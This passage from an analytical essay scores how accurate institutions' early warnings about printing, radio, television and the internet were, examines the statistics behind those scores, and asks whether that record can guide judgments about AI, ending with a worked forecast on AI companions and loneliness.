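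The nine remedies are the Church's licensing of print, German state control of radio, the American rule against using stations for private interests, the League's convention, the removal of Father Coughlin from the air, Norway's state television, the Communications Decency Act, the rabbis' ban and China's censorship. Only China's censorship clearly did what its makers wanted, and it harmed the people it was supposed to protect.

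The lenient count adds four partial successes. Norway's service did not reduce turnout, and the rabbis may have kept the young offline. Broadcasters and an archbishop silenced Coughlin, though his influence lasted. German state control kept the Nazis off the radio for some years, and someone judging it in 1930 would have called it a success. But according to an earlier version of the study by Adena and colleagues, one month of Nazi broadcasting fully undid radio's previous effect against the party.

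### Why 28 claims are worth about as much as four

The usual formulas for statistical error require cases to be independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict another. Claims about the same medium are not independent. The German minister and the League, for example, both assumed that radio could persuade people, and if it had persuaded nobody, both would have been wrong. Claims from the same institution may also be linked. Catholic churchmen made 16 of the 41 claims and branches of the American government made 11, so one habit of thought could affect many claims.

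A standard formula estimates how many independent claims a clustered set is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The 28 testable claims, an average of seven per medium, provide less evidence than 28 independent claims if the verdicts on each medium are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 7 independent claims, and with a correlation of 1, to 4. Nobody has measured this correlation for early judgments of media, but it is unlikely to be near zero.

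The rates are very uncertain. Six successes in 12 independent warnings would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 21 to 79 per cent. If the 12 warnings carried only as much information as four independent ones, with two successes, the interval would run from 7 to 93 per cent. That wider interval excludes almost no rate a forecaster might have believed beforehand.

### No catastrophe in four cases

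None of the four media ended civilisation, and people sometimes take this as strong evidence that the next one won't either. Suppose that each new medium has the same chance, r, of ending civilisation, and that the cases are independent. The chance of getting through four of them is (1 − r)⁴. To find the highest rate that four safe cases leave open at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

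(1 − r)⁴ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Even if each new medium had a 53 per cent chance of ending civilisation, all four would turn out safe about one time in twenty. The 53 per cent figure is an upper limit, and it doesn't imply that the danger is anywhere near that high. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would require about 300 safe media.

A forecaster who wants a single number could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no catastrophes in four cases, it gives (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or about 17 per cent. But that figure comes mostly from the two imaginary cases. Anyone who thinks a printing press obviously could not end civilisation will start with a much lower estimate. They have good reasons to, such as knowing how a press works, and the four safe cases add little to those reasons.

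A further problem is that only survivors can compile the record, so they would find no civilisation-ending medium in it however large the risk had been. The record is more informative about grave harm short of collapse, and it does contain examples of that. Printing helped to divide the two sides of the Thirty Years War, and radio helped a dictatorship to consolidate its power.

### How far should a warning move an estimate?

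A warning's likelihood ratio depends on how often institutions warn about harmless media. If they warn about almost every medium, the ratio is close to 1, and a warning should hardly change a forecaster's estimate.

All the figures in this example are invented. Imagine 100 new media, of which 20 are seriously harmful, so a forecaster starts with an estimate of 20 per cent. Institutions raise a general alarm about 90 per cent of the harmful media and 80 per cent of the harmless ones. They therefore raise it about 18 harmful and 64 harmless media:

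18 ÷ (18 + 64) ≈ 22 per cent

The alarm has moved the estimate by only two points. Now suppose an institution issues a specific warning, which names the harm and how it would come about. Institutions do this for 60 per cent of the harmful media and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, or 12 and 16 media:

12 ÷ (12 + 16) ≈ 43 per cent

The specific warning more than doubles the estimate because institutions seldom issue it for harmless media, although they also issue it for fewer of the harmful ones.

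The four media can supply at best part of the real ratio. Institutions named ten harms that came about at least in part, and at least six of the effects they missed were also harmful. They therefore foresaw a little over 60 per cent of the known harms on these selected lists. But nobody can work out how often they warn about harms that never happen, because that would require a list of all the harms they might have predicted and did not. Counting whole media instead of individual harms does not help, because all four did some harm, which leaves no harmless medium for comparison.

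### Warnings that prevent the harm

Some warnings may look false only because people acted on them, which could seriously distort a long list of failed warnings. This count has only two, and neither failed because people acted on it. Americans bought radios despite the advertisements, and the number of internet users kept growing after the courts struck down the Decency Act.

Remedies could still have prevented the harms predicted in some of the six untestable warnings, such as the rabbis'. If all six were right and the remedies worked, 12 of the 18 warnings would count as correct on the strict count, or 67 per cent. If all six were wrong, the rate would be 33 per cent. The objection therefore makes the rate more uncertain, but we cannot tell from it which way the count is biased.

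A remedy can also help a warning come true, as state control of German radio did once Hitler took office. The minister's warning counts as a success, but that doesn't mean people should have followed his advice.

Promises can be self-defeating in the same way. Venice's councillors expected cheap books but gave one printer a monopoly, which lapsed when he died. LSE research on printing in European cities suggests that the monopoly could have kept prices high, since book prices in a city fell by 25 per cent when one more firm entered the market. Kostylo reports that about a dozen new printers opened shop in Rome and elsewhere in Italy in 1470, while only two did in Venice. She cites a historian who suspected that even the brief monopoly put some of them off Venice.

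### Verdicts that depend on values

The sorting into harms and benefits follows the institutions' own values, some of which many readers will reject. The popes feared heresy, but Dittmar and Seabold found that cities where Protestant ideas spread most were more likely to pass laws providing for public schooling and welfare, which someone who values these might call a benefit. Many people outside China's government would welcome an internet that weakened the government's control over citizens.

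Counting both claims as benefits instead of harms changes the strict rates to 40 per cent for warnings and 50 per cent for promises. The rates for all testable claims together stay at 13 of 28 (46 per cent) on the strict count and 25 of 28 (89 per cent) on the lenient count, because relabelling a prediction does not change how accurate it was. A forecaster who only wants to know whether predicted effects occur can therefore mostly ignore this objection.

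The objection is stronger when the rates are used to decide what to do. The table gives a scribe's lost orders for prayer books the same weight as a dictator's use of radio. A government deciding whether to act would need to know how bad each harm was and who suffered it, and could reasonably take precautions against a grave harm even if warnings of such harms usually proved wrong.

Values can also affect whether a statement is a prediction. Kawohl argues that the Archbishop of Mainz was claiming something like a copyright in Scripture for the Church, and was not mainly concerned with public welfare. If so, his objection to German translations does not belong in the table. Removing it would not change the main rates, because it is untestable.

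### Claims chosen with hindsight

The hardest objection to answer is that hindsight affects which early judgments we collect and how we read them. Everyone who collects early judgments of printing knows about the Reformation, so a papal sentence about heresy stands out, while a sentence about something that never happened is easy to pass over. The same bias affects which documents historians choose to translate and quote. Hindsight also makes vague words look precise. Pius XII's warning about "materialism and hedonism" was easy to get right, since American television was already full of advertisements when he wrote.

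Including promises, dull claims and untestable ones reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If historians have overlooked one failed warning for each of the 12 testable warnings in the table, the strict success rate falls from 6 of 12 to 6 of 24, or from 50 to 25 per cent. Nobody knows whether the true number of overlooked failures is higher or lower than 12.

Explicit scoring rules, like those Hansen and Tickner used for false alarms, would help only if the claims were also chosen fairly. A study of media could take every document that one body issued in the early window, remembered or not. One person would list the claims and set a deadline and a threshold for each, and someone else would look up the outcomes. The person listing the claims should not know how they turned out, which would be difficult to arrange for printing because that person would probably have heard of Luther. Minor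 claims about prices, schools or the book trade would be easier to score fairly, because few people know their outcomes.

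## Does the record apply to early judgments of AI?

The success rates for early judgments of printing, radio, television and the internet apply to AI only if institutions are now making the same kind of judgment about something similar enough. The judgments do seem to be of the same kind, since about half of the 41 claims about the four media came from institutions that accepted the medium on conditions, and most of the prominent bodies that have judged AI also accept it on conditions. It is harder to settle whether AI is similar enough to a medium.

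### How institutions have judged AI so far

*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI and human intelligence, says AI could bring "important innovations in agriculture, education and culture". It says AI could also widen inequality, help a few companies manipulate public opinion, and leave people isolated. It calls for a person to remain responsible for every decision made with AI.

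In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the whole Church, Pope Leo XIV (2026) accepted AI conditionally, heading one passage "A valuable tool that requires vigilance". Readers still disagreed about his stance. The Week's *AI* (2026) described the letter as sounding the alarm, while the theologian Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, found "measured judgments" in it. There is evidence for both readings. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that Leo wants robust regulation and would forbid machines to make life-or-death decisions, but also insists that AI's future depends on choices people make now. Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument* reports that in December he encouraged Nobel laureates to help make AI "an instrument of peace", which suggests that he does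 not want people to do without it.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, had taken a similar position on AI in a June 2023 resolution. Its delegates rejected both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection".

Governments are more divided. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House embraced AI as plainly as Al Gore ever embraced the internet, promising "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once" and calling for fewer rules. The European Union's AI Act, whose first provisions took effect in February 2025, bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts conditions on other risky ones. Several American states regulate the developers of the most capable systems. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and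 New York will do so from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

Chinese institutions have both promoted AI and warned about it. In August 2025 the State Council set out to put AI into most of the economy by 2030. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, could threaten human survival. A LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not a state decision, though, and only its second warning is a forecast, since the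 first describes current models.

Professional bodies have mostly told their members how to use AI. In July 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to check what AI tools produce and to keep clients' information confidential. The American Medical Association voted in June 2025 for a policy saying that doctors should be able to understand how a clinical tool reached its answer. The same month, the American Psychological Association asked for safeguards for adolescents, partly because it feared that attachment to chatbot characters could interfere with real relationships.

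The clearest alarms have come from schools. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) reports that New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists places that have temporarily halted data centre construction, including New York State and Thailand. Those halts are less clear as alarms because they are mostly about land, electricity and local opposition, and contain few predictions about how AI will affect its users.

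Much of what these institutions have said about AI will be hard to score for accuracy in 2050. The Vatican's officials wrote mostly that AI "could" or "may" do things, as their predecessors did about the internet in 2002, and almost any outcome will fit such wording. The professional bodies' advice will also be hard to score, because most of it sets standards for conduct instead of predicting effects.

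### The case for using the record

How accurate early judgments are depends partly on who makes them. Churches, governments and professional associations still respond mainly to harms that someone has complained about, and still have interests of their own. If those traits, rather than anything peculiar to printing or radio, caused their past mistakes, these institutions will probably make similar mistakes about AI.

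Many of the fears are also the same. Several current ones have a close counterpart among the claims about earlier media:

| Fear about AI | Counterpart about an earlier medium | Verdict on the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A wider digital divide (Vatican, 2025) | A two-tier society (Bangemann group, 1994) | Partly borne out |
| A few companies manipulate opinion and the democratic process (Vatican, 2025) | Abusive political influence through radio (Germany's minister of home affairs, 1924) | Borne out |
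| Unemployment (Leo XIV, 2026) | Less work for scribes (Genoa's scribes and illuminators, 1472) | Borne out |
| Isolation (Vatican, 2025) | Harm to some people from long immersion online (Vatican communications council, 2002) | Untestable |

These pairs are more useful than an average over all warnings, because each suggests how a fear might come true. The worst abuse of radio came from a government, so someone worried about AI and elections could ask what a government might do with the technology, as well as a few companies. The pair about work is weaker, because Genoa's scribes spoke of one trade they knew well, while the pope's concern covers whole economies.

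The remedies are also similar. Leo X appointed examiners to read books before printers could publish them, and Leo XIV has asked for independent oversight of AI. An examiner in 1515 could read a finished text before anyone else did, but a chatbot writes its text after the user asks, so only the system itself can be examined in advance. This is why the American state laws are about developers and their safety frameworks.

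In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) makes the fullest argument that AI fits the pattern of earlier technologies. He sees the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press through magazines and elevators to ChatGPT. He argues that lawmakers can't know how a new technology will develop, so their early rules tend to freeze its first designs and protect the largest firms, which help to write them. He would rather let judges apply the general law of fraud, contract and injury, because fraud committed with a new technology is still fraud.

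His cycle fits AI only loosely. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT set off public excitement about AI. He also draws his history from cases of overreaction, leaving out the warnings that proved right. His point about ignorance is stronger, but lawmakers who can't foresee a technology's course also can't foresee that it will be harmless. The general law works best when people can identify who harmed them. A man libeled in a chatbot's output can sue, but no American voter could have sued a television station over the fall in turnout.

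In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) apply the base rate of past alarms to AI. They note that people have feared for the human mind since Socrates complained about writing, and argue that a long run of failed predictions "should lower the prior assigned to any new instance, including this one." This would be sound if they had a complete record of such predictions, but they recalled famous alarms without counting the ones that came true. Half of the testable official warnings about the four media came true. Few of those warnings were about thinking, so the rate for fears of mental decline could be lower than half, but nobody has measured it.

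### Where AI is unlike the earlier media

Books and broadcasts affect the world through the people who read, hear or watch them. This limited even the Nazis' broadcasts, which worked best on people who already partly agreed with them. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can write a program, run it and send off the results without persuading anybody. So the fact that many effects of earlier media were modest is little reassurance about AI agents.

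AI systems that can act also raise the question of control. Vatican officials wrote in 2025 that as AI models become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". No pope or minister worried that a printing press would pursue aims its owner had not given it. There is therefore no earlier claim of this kind to check, and no reason to expect this one to prove right as often as past judgments did.

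Kallel and El Louadi see another difference, even though they favour the base rate. Writing and print stored or spread the results of reasoning, they argue, whereas agentic AI can do the reasoning itself. They discuss a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which this could slowly destroy shared knowledge. When a programmer works through a hard problem and posts the solution, the effort helps the programmer now and everyone else later. An AI system that simply gives the answer provides the first benefit without the second. Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version is:

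next year's knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's knowledge + λ × effort

δ is the share of knowledge that goes out of date or gets lost each year, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds to the common stock. Knowledge settles at the level where additions equal losses, which is λ × effort ÷ δ. If 5 per cent is lost each year and people's efforts add 0.04 a year, on a scale where 1 is the most a society could know, knowledge settles at 0.8. If people make a quarter less effort because AI answers their questions, it settles at 0.6.

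Those numbers are invented, except for the quarter, which is roughly how much the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some of that reasoning may have moved to private chats instead of disappearing. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that AI can add to knowledge directly, as the program AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. If AI added 0.01 a year in the example, the stock would return to 0.8. The full model predicts a collapse only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves, and nobody has measured how sharply they cut it.

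Whether or not the model is right, it concerns what people stop doing, the kind of effect that institutions were worst at foreseeing with earlier media. Nobody in authority foresaw that television would draw Americans away from newspapers that covered Congress. With AI, economists have described such an effect early, with a mechanism that others can test. The share of popes' and ministers' warnings that came true is a poor guide to whether a warning like this will.

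### Warnings from the people who build it

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from its developers. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the pope's letter. In the record, no maker of presses, radios or televisions is among the alarmed institutions, and the electronics companies that helped write Europe's 1994 plan for an information highway were enthusiastic about it.

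Luccioni and LaCroix see the alarm about AI as an inverted moral panic, because it comes from AI companies' own chief executives and leading scientists instead of from outsiders. They think the warnings serve as advertising, because a company that says its technology could destroy civilisation is also saying that the technology is immensely powerful. They add that the same companies ask for subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so they can build faster.

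That gives good reason to discount a chief executive's warning, but not to ignore it. A warning can help sell shares and also be true. It can also hurt the company by inviting regulation or frightening customers, and it is stronger evidence when it does. The advertising theory also doesn't explain why researchers with no product to sell give the same warning, some of whom Luccioni and LaCroix mention themselves. Garland's objection to the word "panic" applies here too, because the word implies that the fear is excessive.

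### Speed, and harms with no precedent

The printing press took about fifty years to reach 205 European cities. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT less than three years after its launch. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that this pace is one of the main differences between AI and earlier revolutions in computing, and that rules for AI would have to work "at software speed".

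Fast adoption leaves officials less time to notice a harm before a technology is hard to change. It also makes the harm harder to measure later. The best evidence on television exists because Denver got its first station four years after Seattle. A company can release a new AI model to most of the world in one afternoon, which leaves no late-adopting city for comparison. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing firms and teams that introduce AI assistants on different dates. The school bans may offer another comparison, though pupils can still use a chatbot at home.

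The gravest fear about AI is that it could kill or permanently disempower most of humanity. No institution is known to have warned that printing or broadcasting would do this, so the record cannot show how often such warnings come true. Makrehchi compares this risk to that of nuclear weapons. Failure could be irreversible in both cases, but fission needs rare materials and large plants, while anyone can copy an AI model once its files are public. He expects AI's ordinary effects to resemble those of earlier technologies and thinks only the extreme ones may differ.

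Dividing the question this way is sensible, but Makrehchi draws too much reassurance from history. He writes that past upheavals, including nuclear weapons, eventually became governable. Survivors compiled that record too, and the nuclear age has lasted only about eighty years.

### Which property carries the comparison?

Someone who calls AI the new printing press might mean that it spreads text cheaply, that it weakens established authorities, or that it changes society quickly. In *AI is (not) the new*, the Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) argue that these are different claims and lead to different policies. They ask anyone who makes such a comparison to specify a site, a logic and a mechanism. The site is the human activity that the technology changes, such as looking something up. The logic is the principle by which it organises that activity. The mechanism is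 the physical or computational process by which the technology works.

A library catalogue and a search engine work differently, but both point readers to a source they can open and judge. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces an answer from statistical patterns in a vast body of text, and the reader may never see where the answer came from. Encyclopedias also summarise subjects, but they have editors whom readers can identify and argue with. A chatbot gives whatever answer its training made probable, in the same tone whether or not scholars agree.

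Qadri and colleagues distinguish between structural effects, which follow from the mechanism itself, and contingent effects, which depend on what people and institutions do with it. In their printing example, the production of thousands of identical copies was structural, while the division of the Church was contingent because it also required translators and friendly princes.

This distinction helps explain which of the old claims came true. Several claims about what the technology itself could do came true in full, including Venice's about cheap books and Pius XI's about preaching to all peoples. Gore's promise of stronger democracies, which depended on what citizens would do with the network, failed. But Alexander VI was right about heresy, a contingent effect, so the pattern is a tendency at most. It is also easier to call an effect structural after it has happened.

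Qadri and colleagues count the loss of visible sources in AI answers as a structural problem. They argue that adding links to a chatbot's answer only partly repairs it, because the model has still blended the sources into new text. If they are right, a warning about this loss deserves more confidence than the general base rate suggests. They admit that the line between structural problems and others is open to dispute. For example, tracing how a model reached an answer may be unavoidably difficult, or it may still be difficult because companies have not spent enough on understanding their models. A forecaster who can't tell which is true should stay closer to the base rate.

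### How early forecasts of AI have fared

Some forecasts about AI are already old enough to check, and the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders came close but were slightly too optimistic.

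The forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet he predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had solved 94 per cent by September.

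These forecasts were about what AI can do and how much customers will pay for it, so their results do not vindicate people who warn of AI's harms. A harm follows only if people also use the ability in a particular way, the use has the predicted effect, and nobody prevents it. Someone who had predicted exactly how much television Americans would watch would not have known from that alone that turnout in congressional elections would fall.

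Todd's results weaken reassurances that rest on AI being unable to do something. They also suggest that promises and warnings that depend on greater capability will become testable sooner than most people thought. The results bear on a test that Makrehchi proposed in 2025, when he argued that AI would remain within the normal pattern of technology as long as simple trends predicted its performance. Most human forecasters have since failed to predict that performance, although this may be because they distrusted the trends.

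Company leaders came closest, which is a reason not to dismiss interested parties. The telephone's developers were also among its best forecasters. Developers know their machines well, but that gives them no advantage in predicting social effects, such as how the machines will change a teenager's friendships.

### A worked example: companions and loneliness

Suppose a professional body warns that AI companions, meaning chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, make young people lonelier. The psychologists' advisory of 2025 came close to saying this, and the Vatican, in its note, feared "a harmful sense of isolation". A forecaster first has to turn the warning into a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that in 2030 young people who regularly use companions will be measurably lonelier, on average, than they would have been without them.

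The forecaster next has to choose a class of past warnings. The closest one is official warnings about what a medium would do to the young, but there are at most four of these across the four media, and only two can be tested. Pius XII's warning that children would imitate the screen was partly borne out, and the American Congress was right that children would come across pornography. Two cases are too few, so the forecaster has to use all 12 testable warnings. The strict count is the right one because the claim is about an average, and harm to a few users would not satisfy it. By that count, 6 of the 12 came true, which gives even odds. Allowing for failed warnings that historians may have overlooked could lower the rate to 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. Keeping both figures is safer than picking one.

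The rate is already based on claims that some institution had warned about, so raising it because a professional body has issued a warning would count the same evidence twice. There is also no need to lower it for the body's motives, unless they are stronger than usual. Psychologists may lose clients to chatbots, but the class already includes Genoa's scribes, who were losing work to printers.

The third step is to adjust for differences in how the harm would occur. Radio and television took time that people might have spent with friends. An AI companion can also take the friend's place, since it answers, remembers and is always available, which makes the warning more plausible. There is also less reason to expect the harm to fade. The loneliness of Pittsburgh's new internet users mostly faded, probably because their friends came online too, but an AI companion doesn't become a better way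 to reach friends when they get companions too.

However, a lonely person may get real comfort from a chatbot, or practise on it before talking to people. The Vatican's officials accepted that AI could help people form genuine connections. Luccioni and LaCroix cite research that found that early fears about companions were often exaggerated. On balance, the mechanism seems to support the warning slightly, so the forecaster might multiply the odds by 1.5. That number is a judgment, and a reasonable person could choose one below 1.

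There is also direct evidence about AI use. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

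The link with loneliness is a correlation, and one would expect to find it even if companions did no harm, because lonely people have more reason to seek one out. Suppose a survey would show the link 90 per cent of the time if companions do make people lonelier and 75 per cent of the time if they don't. Those invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The two starting points then lead to:

1 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, or about 64 per cent

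1/3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, or about 38 per cent

A forecaster who thought the mechanism worked in the opposite direction, and divided by 1.5 instead, would get about 44 and 21 per cent. The estimates therefore range from one chance in five to nearly two in three, and the survey of 16,000 people changed them less than the choice of starting rate or the guess about mechanism did. The survey would have been much more informative if Gallup had followed the same people from before they first used a companion.

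Even the low figure may be enough to justify a minor precaution. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. A ban would need a stronger case, because it would also take companion chatbots away from any young people they help. An experiment could narrow the range far more than another survey. Researchers could offer a companion chatbot to a random half of a group of willing students and compare the two halves' loneliness a year later. Economists used a similar method when they paid randomly chosen Americans to leave Facebook.
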